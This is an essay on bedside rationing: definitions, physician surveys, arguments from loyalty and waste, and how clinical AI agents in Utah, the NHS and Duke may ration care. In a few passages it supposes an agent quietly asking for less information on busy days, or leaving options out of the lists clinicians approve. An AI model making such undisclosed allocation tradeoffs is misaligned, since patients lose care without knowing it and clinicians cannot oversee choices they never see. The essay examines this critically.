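# Bedside rationing and the role of clinical AI agents

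## Scarcity in medicine, the levels at which limits are set, and clinical AI agents

Rationing in health care means letting people go without beneficial care because resources are limited. In bedside rationing, the treating doctor makes that choice case by case to save resources for someone else. Doctors and ethicists have disagreed about this practice for decades. The disagreement now extends to AI agents, because hospitals and clinics have begun to let them take steps in patient care that only staff used to take.

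Suppose, for example, that an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. One is a woman on a medical ward with pneumonia, whose breathing is getting worse. The other is a man in the emergency department with a bloodstream infection and falling blood pressure. The ward doctor is treating the woman and has never met the man. In this invented example, the woman's chance of survival is 70% on the ward and 85% in the unit, while the man's is 30% where he is and 65% in the unit. The expected number of survivors is 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15 if the woman gets the bed and 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35 if the man does. Anyone responsible for both patients therefore has a reason to give the bed to the man, but the ward doctor is responsible only for the woman, who would clearly benefit from it.

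The doctor has several honest options. She can request the bed immediately and describe the woman's condition in the most urgent terms that are true. She can wait an hour to see whether the antibiotics work. She can call the emergency department, ask who else needs the bed, and perhaps then hold back her request. Real doctors almost never have the percentages, and she would know her own patient far better than a stranger described over the phone.

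### Why every health system sets limits

Perhaps the hospital should have had two beds, and a richer or better-run hospital would face this choice less often, but it would still face it. An intensive care bed consists mostly of staff time, so a unit that never turned anyone away would have to keep nurses idle on ordinary nights when they could be doing other work. Medicine also has no natural point at which more care stops helping. One more scan or day of observation helps somebody a little, and no budget could cover everything that would help. For donor organs, money is not the main constraint.

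Countries differ in how they limit care. Where price limits care, people who cannot pay go without. Where public funding covers most care, waiting lists and coverage rules do more of the limiting. Most systems mix these methods. Patients in US metropolitan areas wait an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor, 16% longer than in 2009, according to a 2025 survey by the staffing company AMN Healthcare, cited in Kayser's *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

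Some of this scarcity comes from waste. At the conference Kayser covered, Will Kimbrough, chief clinical AI officer at Amazon Health Services, said that low-value tasks fill much of a primary care doctor's day. If he is right, better tools can free a good deal of capacity. Capacity would still be limited, however, and those gains would not help a doctor who has two patients and one bed tonight.

### The three levels

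Decisions at three levels produced the ward doctor's problem.

At the national level, a legislature sets a health budget, or a public agency decides which treatments the public system will pay for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence makes such judgments about new drugs. Such decisions, made years before either patient fell ill, affected how many intensive care nurses the region could afford.

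At the level of the hospital or insurer, managers decide how many beds to staff and write the criteria for admission to the unit. Insurers decide which drugs to cover and which treatments need prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve the care in advance or it won't pay. Limits set at either of these upper levels and applied to all similar patients count as institutional allocation.

The lowest level is the single patient. Here a clinician decides whether to order the scan, make the referral or ask for the bed.

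Limits set at the upper levels affect people whom nobody has yet identified. An agency that declines to fund a drug does not know which patients will go without it, whereas a ward doctor knows whose breathing is failing. The levels also overlap. A unit's admission policy may reserve beds for patients "likely to benefit", which someone at the bedside must then judge. A doctor can defeat the policy by overstating her patient's chances, or tighten it by understating them. Much of the argument about bedside rationing concerns the decisions that rules leave to judgment.

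### Two duties and four principles

The ward doctor has a duty of loyalty to the woman. A sick person who cannot judge her own treatment has to rely on someone who can, and she needs to know whose interests that person is serving. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, treat the relationship between patient and physician as the normative core of clinical practice. They point out that its basic situation, a vulnerable person facing a medical expert, has outlasted large changes in medical morality such as the decline of paternalism.

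The duty to be fair among patients conflicts with a doctor's duty to advocate for her own. The man's claim to the bed does not depend on which doctor is treating him or how well that doctor argues. If every doctor presses as hard as possible for her own patient, beds go to the patients with the most persuasive doctors.

An advocate is a clinician who acts out of loyalty to the patient and leaves it to others to set limits on care. A gatekeeper controls access to care and may refuse it to save resources. Much of the difficulty with bedside rationing arises because many doctors are expected to be both.

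Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for conflicts like this one, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. It consists of four principles:

- **Autonomy**: respect the decisions of a patient who is able to make them. If the woman has refused a ventilator, the case changes completely.
- **Beneficence**: act for the patient's good. The bed would help her.
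- **Nonmaleficence**: do not cause harm. Intensive care carries harms of its own, such as delirium and hospital infections.
- **Justice**: distribute benefits and burdens fairly. This is where the man in the emergency department usually enters the ward doctor's reasoning.

The four principles have no fixed ranking, and each one applies unless another outweighs it in a particular case, so naming them does not settle who gets the bed. Justice is especially open to interpretation. It may favor the patient who would gain most, the one who is worst off, or the one who asked first, or it may call for a coin toss. Researchers have since used the four principles to score how language models decide about care. In these experiments, an answer scored as "justice" reflects whichever version of justice the experimenters wrote into the options.

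### What a clinical AI agent is

People who build and use these systems do not agree on what an agent is. Stroud and Sharp (2026), in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, use the term for a generative AI system that carries out multi-step tasks autonomously with limited human oversight. Ranisch and Salloch distinguish single agents, which perform specific tasks, from "agentic AI", coordinated networks of agents that pursue complex goals. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 and found no shared meaning. Developers talked about planning, memory and the use of software tools. Clinicians tended to mean an automated workflow with fixed steps. One interviewee refused to call most current systems agentic.

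A clinical AI agent is an AI system that does more than answer questions and takes steps in patient care, such as triaging messages, proposing orders or requesting approval. A system that prepares the renewal of a blood pressure drug and sends it to the pharmacy is an agent, even if a doctor signs every renewal first, but a chatbot that only explains what the drug does is not. Supervised agents still matter to questions of scarcity, because a doctor who reviews an agent's proposals can reject a bad one but may never learn of one that the agent did not make.

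When Aránguiz Dias and colleagues did their interviews, humans oversaw nearly all clinical AI, and the researchers concluded that fully autonomous systems did not exist in clinical settings. Research from the same period was consistent with this. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. They found that agents were good at giving advice grounded in retrieved documents, but about 59% of the studies had no working capability for treatment planning and prescription. Both findings are now dated. The English health service has since approved an AI physiotherapist that treats patients unsupervised, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026), and one American state has set out to automate prescription renewals.

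### Agents at work in 2026

That state is Utah, whose AI office waived certain rules so that a company named Doctronic could renew prescriptions by chatbot. The service started in January 2026. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient proves their identity, and the agent asks about prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either renews the drug and sends the order to a local pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* permits renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days and rules out new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries.

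The pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that this review covers the first 250 patients. Doctors were still reviewing all refills in July, but the company expected to move to full automation soon. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The experiment nonetheless grew, and Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October it included pilots from three more companies and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

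In July 2026 NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced an AI triage tool inside the NHS App, due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians so they can set priorities. A trial at one practice in Sussex cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, though The Next Web noted that nobody had independently published that figure.

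American health systems have mostly started by using AI agents for phone calls. On November 17, 2026, Amazon Web Services announced that its Connect Health agents could handle whole patient calls, including bookings and refill requests. The company does not let the agents give clinical advice, and it sends every request for a controlled substance to a pharmacist. Two weeks later, the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina said it would extend a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

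### Where scarcity enters an agent's work

An interviewee told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that startups concentrate on prior authorization and billing because mistakes there do little harm. The researchers found agents working well in these and other administrative jobs, such as scheduling. The interviewee may be right about patient safety in the narrow sense, but health systems also use prior authorization and scheduling to decide who gets care and how soon, so much of the work that developers choose because it looks safe involves allocating care.

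Duke's endocrinology division receives hundreds of messages a week through its patient portal, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a team of nurses who intercept all of them, answer some and forward the rest. An agent that sorts such a queue cannot move one patient up without moving others down. At the cancer institute, according to Hughes, the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds during the voice agent's pilot. That may be pure gain if the callers who no longer got straight through had non-clinical requests, such as for a parking permit, but if some of them would have been better off talking to a nurse, the agent has rationed nursing time. The figure only counts calls, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

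Appointments work the same way. Duke uses AI to read the charts of newly diagnosed cancer patients and work out the right provider and time window for each visit, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation presents as help for its schedulers. In England, a tool called Smart Triage already offers each patient who needs an appointment an average of 61 slots, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026). Patients are also beginning to use their own software. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients' agents to seek appointments and thinks health systems must either block them or build their own. An agent that checks for cancellations all night serves its owner's interests, but it leaves fewer early slots for people who don't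 have one.

With drugs, money or a doctor's attention may be scarce. An agent that proposes a treatment will often have a cheaper and a more expensive option, and somebody has to decide whether price should count when the more expensive one is slightly better. In Utah, prescribers are scarce. The state office considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve a patient's full health record or arrange a telehealth visit before any renewal. It recommended strongly encouraging these steps instead, partly because a requirement would shut out people who have no regular doctor. This was institutional allocation, since a state agency made the tradeoff in a public document. An agent that asked for less information on busy days without disclosing it would be making a similar tradeoff on its own.

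Beds are the furthest from current practice. *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that Duke Health has adopted software that uses data on beds, staffing and patients to forecast capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead. Requesting a bed would go a step further. A treatment agent, which works for a patient and that patient's clinicians, could monitor the woman with pneumonia through the evening, detect her falling oxygen level and request the intensive care bed. It would have to choose when to file the request and how urgent to make her case sound. Unlike the ward doctor, it might also have access to the man's record. The hospital could also run an allocation agent, which would apply the unit's admission criteria to every request on the institution's behalf.

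Some tools already do both jobs. The NHS App's triage tool advises the patient using it, and Jim Mackey, the chief executive of NHS England, also expects it to help those most in need of a GP appointment get one sooner. These aims are usually compatible. When they conflict, a patient sent to the pharmacy cannot easily tell whether that advice was best for them or was meant to free an appointment for someone in greater need.

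Anyone who deploys such an agent therefore has to decide whether, when care is scarce, it should be an advocate for the patient it serves, a gatekeeper for everyone else's sake, or something in between. They also have to work out how a hospital, a regulator or a patient can make sure that the agent keeps to that role.

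## What counts as bedside rationing

Doctors who argue about bedside rationing do not always mean the same thing by it, and some of their disagreements turn out to be about the word. Many later researchers have borrowed the definition of two American physicians, Peter Ubel and Susan Goold. Ubel and Goold (1997), in *Recognizing bedside rationing*, set three conditions, and a doctor's action has to meet all of them:

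1. Benefit: the doctor withholds, withdraws or does not recommend a service that she herself judges to be medically best for the patient.
2. Purpose: she does so mainly for the financial interests of someone else, who may be an insurer, society at large or the doctor herself.
3. Control: she has control over whether the patient gets the service.

Rhee (2011), in *Identifying Bedside Rationing*, retells a case that meets all three. A man arrives at an emergency department with a heart attack. One clot-dissolving drug, tissue plasminogen activator, is slightly better for his condition than another, streptokinase, but costs ten times as much. The doctor gives him streptokinase because she thinks the extra benefit isn't worth the money, and this is bedside rationing even if she is right.

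An older definition did not require a particular purpose. Witlen (2003), in *Physicians' Role in Cost Containment*, quotes Ubel and Robert Arnold's 1995 description of bedside rationing as withholding beneficial care that doctors "were free to offer". A doctor who withheld the better drug because she disliked the patient would meet that definition, but not the 1997 one.

The word "financial" also makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose the ward doctor with the pneumonia patient holds back her request for the last intensive care bed so that a sicker stranger can have it. She chooses to give up something that would help her patient, but she does it to save a life rather than money. Goold excludes such cases. In *Physicians often ration care without realizing it* (1997), she explains that deciding whether to put someone on the waiting list for a heart is not bedside rationing, because the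 decision does not depend on anyone's finances, though it may be another kind of rationing. Ubel (2002), in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, later restated the purpose as saving "societal resources", which can include a bed or an hour of a nurse's time, so the ward doctor is rationing under that wider definition.

### Hard cases

Futile care fails the benefit condition. Rubin and Truog (2017), in *What to Do When There Aren't Enough Beds in the PICU*, discuss a children's intensive care unit where long-stay patients fill the beds and operations have to wait. They reserve "futile" for treatment that cannot achieve its physiological aim, such as resuscitating a patient whose heart has ruptured. Other treatments work physiologically, but doctors consider the goal or the odds of reaching it unreasonable. Rubin and Truog call these "potentially inappropriate" and want disputes over them settled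 through a formal process that includes the family. A doctor who rations compares patients with one another, while a doctor who judges futility compares a treatment with a standard, so the number of free beds doesn't affect the judgment. Rubin and Truog warn against using futility to justify rationing, or scarcity to justify a finding of futility, which is tempting when the unit is full.

Whether withholding a treatment counts as rationing can depend on who decides that it has no benefit. *Professional Judgment and Justice* describes an intensive care team that turns away a dying man because the team believes he would never leave the unit alive, although his family wants him intubated. The essay says it is unclear whether this is rationing, since the team judges that the man loses nothing, but his family disagrees. Under Ubel and Goold's wording, the doctor's judgment decides, so a doctor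 who sincerely regards every small benefit as no benefit would never count as rationing.

Wasteful care seems an easier case, because nobody loses by going without it. *From an Ethics of Rationing to an Ethics of Waste Avoidance* (Brody, 2012) put such spending at 30% or more of the US health budget. Its main example is high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for advanced breast cancer. Doctors once thought this treatment gave perhaps a 10% chance of significantly longer life, and insurers who refused to pay for it lost a great deal of public trust. Later data suggested the chance was zero.

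Ubel's treatment of a more ordinary case suggests that the insurers were rationing. Some doctors start patients with acid reflux on a cheap, weaker drug and deny that this is rationing, because many patients do just as well on it. Ubel replies that a doctor cannot know in advance which patients those are, so at the time of the decision the better drug gives each patient a better chance. By the same reasoning, an insurer who believed the 10% figure and refused to pay was rationing, even though the patient lost nothing. In an essay printed with Brody's, Gregg Bloche cites critics' point that useless care is easy to recognize afterwards but much harder to recognize when the decision is made.

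Choosing the cheaper of two equally good drugs is not rationing, and Ubel and Goold praise it. In doubtful cases, they suggest the doctor ask herself whether she would provide the service if it were free, or if the patient were paying.

A doctor who withholds a service to save the patient money does not meet the purpose condition, though Ubel adds that the doctor ought to ask how the patient wants to spend that money. One of the 1997 cases is harder to classify: a health plan covers allergy drugs but not the sensitization shots that would probably work better, and the doctor mentions only the drugs. Ubel and Goold call this "self-imposed rationing". It is hard to see whose money the doctor saved, since the plan would not have paid for the shots anyway, but they are surely right that not mentioning the shots took a choice away from the patient.

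A formulary, the list of drugs that a hospital or plan will supply, limits a doctor's control over what to prescribe. If the plan requires doctors to try the cheap reflux drug first, Ubel says that the plan is rationing, not the doctor. Rubin and Truog count a doctor's acceptance of formulary limits as rationing by clinicians. The two views are compatible if "rationing" covers limits at every level and "bedside rationing" covers only those the doctor could have lifted. But doctors can often lift more limits than the rules suggest. At one institution where Ubel worked, a gastroenterologist had to approve every prescription for the expensive reflux drugs. The gastroenterologists got so tired of the phone calls that they told their colleagues to just write that they had approval.

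In another case from 1997, a county hospital without an MRI scanner pays for six patients a year to have scans elsewhere. A neurologist, thinking that someone later in the year may need a scan more, tells a patient with a weak reason for one that he doesn't need it. Rhee classes this as rationing because the neurologist chooses which patients get scans, even though the hospital set the number. He adds that the neurologist should tell the patient the truth, which is that the scan is unavailable rather than useless.

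*Who Should Ration?* (Rosoff, 2017) suggests that doctors may ration their own time more often than anything else. The clinic sets fifteen-minute appointments, but the doctor decides when to run over. A doctor who cuts a visit short because the waiting room is full is rationing under the wider definition, but not under the strictly financial one.

### Three kinds of rationing by clinical judgment

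Nearly all of these cases leave something to the clinician's judgment. In *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment*, Hurst and Danis (2007) sort such decisions by who the patient is competing with.

In triage, identified patients compete for a resource, as when two people need the last intensive care bed. Hurst and Danis also give a less dramatic example. A team has 90 minutes to visit ten beds on its morning round, an average of nine minutes each. Many patients need longer, and those in the first beds tend to get it, so those in the last beds barely get adequate attention. The team could instead give every bed nine minutes, spend more time on the unstable patients, or start from the other end on alternate days.

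A doctor may also compare her patient with patients who have not yet appeared. For example, a healthy 40-year-old may ask for a flu shot during a shortage, while the campaign to vaccinate the elderly is still under way. Nobody else is waiting in the room, but giving him a dose might later leave none for someone who could die of flu. The neurologist with six scans a year is in the same position.

The doctor may also judge that a benefit is too small for its cost. A woman has metastatic breast cancer and heart disease, and guidelines for heart disease recommend a statin to lower her cholesterol. Statins are not in short supply, so the doctor has to decide whether she would benefit enough to justify prescribing one. She is competing for money with everyone who pays into the same health plan or tax system. The choice of streptokinase is another example of this kind of judgment.

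Hurst and Danis count it as rationing when a doctor withholds treatment from a dying patient because she expects it to do only slightly more good than harm and thinks that benefit is too small to make treatment reasonable. They do not count it as rationing if she expects the treatment to do more harm than good. They think all three kinds of bedside rationing can be acceptable and propose six conditions for doing them fairly.

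### The dispute over the word

Many doctors accept bedside rationing but are reluctant to call it rationing. Ubel and David Asch asked 1,000 American internists about a doctor who saves society money by offering a cheaper, less effective test for colon cancer. Only 20% thought this was inappropriate. When asked whether it was rationing, 40% said yes, 40% said no and 20% did not know.

In *Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians*, Sheeler, Mundell and colleagues (2016) tested how doctors respond to the word "ration". Each doctor in a national survey saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a statement about daily patient care. 88% agreed that they had a responsibility to exercise "wise financial resource stewardship", 81% to promote "cost consciousness", and 22% "to ration". Squeamishness about the word probably explains much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because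 stewardship includes cutting waste and a doctor can consistently accept the first statement and reject the last.

Tilburt and Sulmasy (2017), in *Context and scale*, propose to stop using the word. They prefer "allocation" and would describe each decision by its scale, from one clinician's choice to a government's, and by its context. In ordinary allocation, resources are limited only in the way that they always are. Extraordinary re-allocation takes place in a severe shortage of something specific that has no substitute. Both distinctions are matters of degree, but their examples fit in a grid:

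| | Ordinary allocation | Extraordinary re-allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Setting the budget of the US National Institutes of Health | Distributing an antibiotic after an anthrax attack |
| Micro | Deciding whether to order a CT scan for a headache | Assigning intensive care beds on a very busy night |

The grid makes it easier to see where people disagree. According to Tilburt and Sulmasy, everyone accepts that doctors may have to ration beds in a disaster, and the dispute is over when else they may ration care. The need to ration in a disaster does not by itself justify skipping the CT scan.

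Classifying decisions by scale and context puts a scan that a doctor skips because it would be useless in the same category as one she skips because it is expensive, although only the second patient gives anything up. The word "allocation" also draws attention to the people who receive a resource and away from those who go without. Ubel keeps the harsher word, "rationing", for that reason. He thinks it forces people to consider the moral implications of their decisions, which a euphemism might help them overlook. Scale and context help describe a doctor's situation, but the three conditions are still needed to describe what she did.

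### How common it is, and how often patients are told

To get honest answers, researchers mostly describe rationing without using the word. In 2012, Sheeler and colleagues asked doctors whether they had refrained from using any of ten services because of cost to the health system, even when it was best for the patient. Of 2,541 respondents, 53% said they had done so in the past six months. Drugs (48%) and MRI scans (45%) were the most common, while 11% had held back a referral to intensive care. Only 15% of the same doctors agreed that they should sometimes deny costly, beneficial services to some patients because others need them more.

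*Bedside rationing by general practitioners* (Lauridsen, Norup and Rossel, 2008) surveyed 600 randomly chosen Danish general practitioners by post, of whom 330 replied. The questionnaire described two invented patients, one with high blood pressure and one with high cholesterol, and listed the possible drugs with their prices. About 95% of the doctors considered a tradeoff between quality and cost to the health system relevant to the choice, and 90% said that such a tradeoff had been relevant to their own decisions within the past month. Doctors can consider cost relevant without basing their choice on it, so these figures are an upper limit on the rate of rationing. But only 35% would have told the patient with high blood pressure about the expensive treatments, which suggests that many did act on cost.

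*Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (de Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which doctors were asked more directly what they had done. The online questionnaire went to 1,139 internists and residents at eleven hospitals, and 203 (18%) completed it. Of those, 64% had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective and more expensive one was available, though only 6% did so often. With such a low response rate, the true share could be a good deal higher or lower.

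Scarcity is much more severe in Ethiopia, where public hospitals had no more than 30 fully equipped intensive care beds for about 96 million people. *A survey of Ethiopian physicians' experiences of bedside rationing* (Defaye, Desalegn and colleagues, 2015) covers 587 of the 640 doctors who were given questionnaires at 49 public hospitals in 2013. Two-thirds had restricted one patient's treatment so that someone who could benefit more would get the resources. Daily or weekly, 47% limited laboratory tests to save their hospital money and 39% gave a second-best treatment. More than half had seen patients die and believed scarcity was the cause, and over 60% said that their institution had no guideline for admission to intensive care. Almost all (95%) had also given up a preferred treatment because the patient could not pay. Ubel and Goold's definition does not count this as bedside rationing,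 so it leaves out a great deal of deprivation.

Doctors often don't tell patients when cost has affected their treatment. Among the Danish doctors who considered cost to the health system relevant, 55% would tell the patient about a tradeoff that affected how well the drug worked, and 50% about one that affected side effects. Most of those who would keep quiet thought the information would be of no use to the patient. Of the Dutch doctors who answered the question about disclosure, 24% never told patients that they had chosen a cheaper and less effective treatment, and 12% always did. Yet 73% of all Dutch respondents agreed at least somewhat that a doctor should explain such a decision.

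All these figures are self-reported, and the surveys asked different questions, so they cannot be used to rank countries. They probably also miss some rationing, because doctors can only report what they notice themselves doing.

### The three conditions applied to software

Ubel and Goold wrote for doctors, who each have their own judgment, motives and power to prescribe. With a clinical AI agent, one group trains the model, another writes its instructions and a clinician may approve its proposals, so the three conditions can apply to different parties.

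The first element to consider is benefit. The closest, though imperfect, equivalent in an agent to a doctor's "best clinical judgment" is the option it proposes when cost plays no part. Ubel and Goold ask whether the doctor would provide the service if it were free. With an agent, someone can test this by running the same case with and without prices and checking whether the proposal changes. Unlike a doctor, a fresh copy of the agent would not remember the first run. Researchers who test language models often vary a case in this way.

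The experiment detects only cost considerations that are included in the case. Ubel describes colleagues who argued that yearly eye exams for people with mild diabetes prevent too little blindness to justify their cost. He expected that guidelines would move to longer intervals and that doctors who followed them would ration without realizing it. A model trained on such guidelines, or on records of what cost-conscious doctors ordered, could recommend the longer interval without processing a price.

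The supervising clinician's judgment is therefore a better standard, at least while she remains responsible for the decision, though it won't always match the agent's. Ranisch and Salloch expect that doctors and patients will have to reconcile conflicting recommendations from clinicians and AI agents, which makes shared decisions more demanding. Whether a recommendation counts as rationing also depends on the reasons for it. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent managing a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of therapy and wants aggressive treatment regardless of the prognosis. The agent recommends palliative care because further treatment would be very toxic and add little survival. This overrides the patient's wishes, but it is not rationing, since nobody is trying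 to save resources. It would be rationing if the drug's price had been the deciding factor, even though the recommendation might be worded identically.

Purpose is harder to identify when an agent is involved. *Six Interventions* also warns that agents' reasoning could favor cheaper care and "inadvertently" shift medicine toward cost containment. Under the 1997 definition, inadvertent bedside rationing is nearly a contradiction. When cost enters through a prompt, the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, and an auditor can read the prompt. When cost enters through training, a developer may have rewarded cheaper plans on purpose, or the training records may have come from hospitals that were short of scanners. In the second case, patients go without scans even though nobody intended it. The sensible fix is to ask about causes instead of motives, namely whether the agent would have proposed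 the better option if the scarcity had not influenced its instructions or training. That question makes sense for software, though it may be hard to answer.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found near-total human oversight in healthcare, which they attribute to safety, regulatory and liability constraints. They also argue that the way people describe these systems affects who gets the blame. This oversight seems to leave control with the clinician, but she controls what is missing from a list she approves only if she thinks of it. Rosoff describes composing "menus" of reasonable options as an inherent part of medical practice, and an agent that drafts the list takes over much of that work. A clinician with forty lists to approve in a morning is much less likely to add an unfamiliar specialist service that the agent left out than a common drug. The economist Alan Williams, whom Maynard (1998)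 quotes in *Our Certain Fate*, defined rationing to include care that is "simply not offered".

### Three worked cases

Suppose a hospital instructs its agent to propose the cheaper drug whenever two are suitable. If "suitable" means equally good, nobody is rationing. If it includes slightly worse drugs, patients with reflux will get the weaker drug, and the hospital has put its aim of saving money in writing. A fixed rule that covers all similar patients is institutional allocation, which the agent only carries out. An instruction to "take cost into account", however, leaves the agent to decide, patient by patient, how much benefit to give up for how much money. This is bedside rationing, except that the agent does it instead of a clinician. The clinician's role depends on what the agent shows her. If it shows her both drugs and the price difference, she can choose, and she is also rationing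 if she signs for the weaker drug to save the hospital money. If it shows her only the cheaper drug, she may assume it is the best one.

Suppose an agent ranks the messages in a clinic's inbox, and the nurses answer them from the top until their shift ends. Those at the bottom wait until morning. The delay does little harm to someone who wants a form signed, so the benefit condition fails, but it may seriously harm someone with a new symptom. Although no money is saved, the nurses' time goes to other patients, so this is rationing on the wider reading and triage in Hurst and Danis's scheme. The agent changes who waits, but it did not create the shortage. Without it, the nurses might answer messages in order of arrival, which also rations their time, and 41% of the Ethiopian doctors said they allocate scarce resources that way. The clinic is setting the limit if the agent applies criteria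 that the clinic wrote, but if it uses a learned score that nobody at the clinic can explain, the clinic has handed over the choice without deciding how to make it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that systems which influence allocation need auditable logic, with documentation of how their estimates of benefit affect priority. It also cautions that maximizing total benefit can conflict with fairness between groups of patients.

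An omitted referral is the most troublesome case. An agent drafts a plan for a man with protein in his urine but leaves out a referral to a kidney specialist who would have helped him. The agent may have underestimated the benefit, which is a clinical error and not rationing. The clinic may have told it to limit referrals, which anyone who read the prompt would discover. Or it may have learned from the records of doctors who seldom referred anyone because the waiting list was long. In that last case, deleting every mention of cost from the prompt would not bring the referral back, and someone would find the omission only by comparing the agent's plans with what independent specialists recommend for the same patients.

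The man's doctor reads the plan, finds no problems and approves it. She could have added the referral but did not think of it, so she did not leave it out to save resources. The developer never saw the patient, and the clinic gave no instruction about referrals. No one involved meets all three of Ubel and Goold's conditions, although the man has gone without useful care because specialists were scarce.

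## The case for doctors who serve only the patient in front of them

Opponents of bedside rationing usually accept that somebody has to limit care. Tilburt and Sulmasy describe them as aware of rising costs and not opposed to setting limits. They question whether a doctor may ration at all, outside rare emergencies such as a disaster, whereas supporters ask how to do it responsibly. Only the argument from loyalty to the patient would still count against a doctor who rationed with perfect fairness and skill. The arguments about unequal treatment, competence and the use of the savings concern how doctors would ration in practice, so better training or a different health system could in principle answer them. Whether each argument holds for software depends partly on whether it concerns rationing itself or the way doctors would carry it out.

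### Cutting waste first

Some opponents deny that the time for rationing has come. The philosopher Arthur Schafer, in *Bedside Rationing by Physicians* (2001), argued that society should not accept rationing as inevitable, at least in the short term. He saw much waste and duplication in Canadian health care and even more in American, and he feared that a debate about withholding useful care would distract people from eliminating useless care. It is hard to fault the moral premise that nobody should take something useful from a patient while the same money could come from care that helps no one.

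In *Rationing Health Care*, Pellegrino (1986) made this a condition of any legitimate rationing. Edmund Pellegrino, a physician who directed the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, estimated that eliminating unnecessary tests would save $15 to $20 billion a year, roughly 4% to 5% of what the United States then spent on health care. He thought unnecessary operations and drugs wasted even more. He noted that keeping 70,000 people with kidney failure alive cost $2.5 billion a year, while Americans spent $30 billion on tobacco and $65 billion on cosmetics. He doubted that a country that spent its money this way had to ration health care.

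Waste is hard to cut because some group earns income from it. Howard Bauchner, writing as editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, pointed out that this is true of high prices, unneeded tests and similar targets. He found broad agreement only about administrative costs.

Even eliminating all waste would not end scarcity. The sociologist David Mechanic, in *Professional Judgment and the Rationing of Medical Care*, attributes rising costs to new technology, an aging population and growing public expectations, all of which would continue after the waste was gone. Brody put waste at 30% of health spending in the United States. If all of it disappeared overnight and health care's share of national income then grew by 3% a year, that share would return to its old level in about twelve years.

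No health system will ever be free of waste, so the argument for cutting waste first needs a point at which rationing becomes acceptable. Daniel Strech and Marion Danis, whom Tilburt and Sulmasy cite, called in 2014 for "benchmarks of efficiency" that would help justify rationing in a system that still has some waste. Without a benchmark, policymakers can put off decisions about rationing forever while doctors go on rationing quietly, as the surveys show many do.

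### Loyalty to the patient

Norman Levinsky, who chaired medicine at Boston University, put the loyalty argument most bluntly in a 1984 essay, "The Doctor's Master". He wrote that doctors must do "everything they believe may benefit each patient without regard to cost". Howard Hiatt had written in 1975 that a doctor "must do all that is permitted" for the patient. Ubel, in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, quotes both men as part of the same tradition. But Hiatt's word "permitted" allows for limits set by others, though not by the doctor herself.

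Ubel rejects this tradition but explains its premises well by comparing a doctor with a car mechanic. Both know more than their customers and have tools their customers lack. But patients also depend on their doctors emotionally, because illness makes people vulnerable, and legally, because only certain professionals may order drugs and perform procedures. Much more is also at stake in medical care than in car repair. For these reasons, many ethicists regard a doctor as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act for a person who may be unable to pursue their own interests.

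Pellegrino adds that doctors publicly promise, when they take their oath, to put the sick ahead of their own interests, and that patients rely on this promise. Illness makes the patient the weaker party, so the doctor has to protect them. Pellegrino calls a doctor who also guards society's money a double agent, and ends by quoting the Gospel of Luke, "No servant can serve two masters." The physician Marcia Angell later used "double agent" in the title of a 1993 essay against bedside rationing.

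He would still let society ration in a true economic emergency. The public would have to choose the principle and rank the services, and everyone who sought care would have to know the rules. Doctors would work within those limits and protest against any that harmed patients. A patient who was refused treatment could then see that society as a whole had refused it, on terms that applied to everyone.

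Much of Pellegrino's essay is about doctors' own financial interests, which are a separate problem. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, had begun to pay hospitals a fixed price for each of 471 groups of diagnoses, so a hospital lost money on patients who needed more care than average. Pellegrino compares two patients with pneumonia. One is middle-aged, was previously healthy and has a comfortable home, and the other is a chronically ill elderly widow who lives alone. The widow needs a longer stay, and a doctor under pressure to discharge her has a conflict of interest. The ward doctor who gives up an intensive care bed for a stranger gains nothing by it. Her conflict is between two obligations, so reforming how hospitals pay doctors would not remove it.

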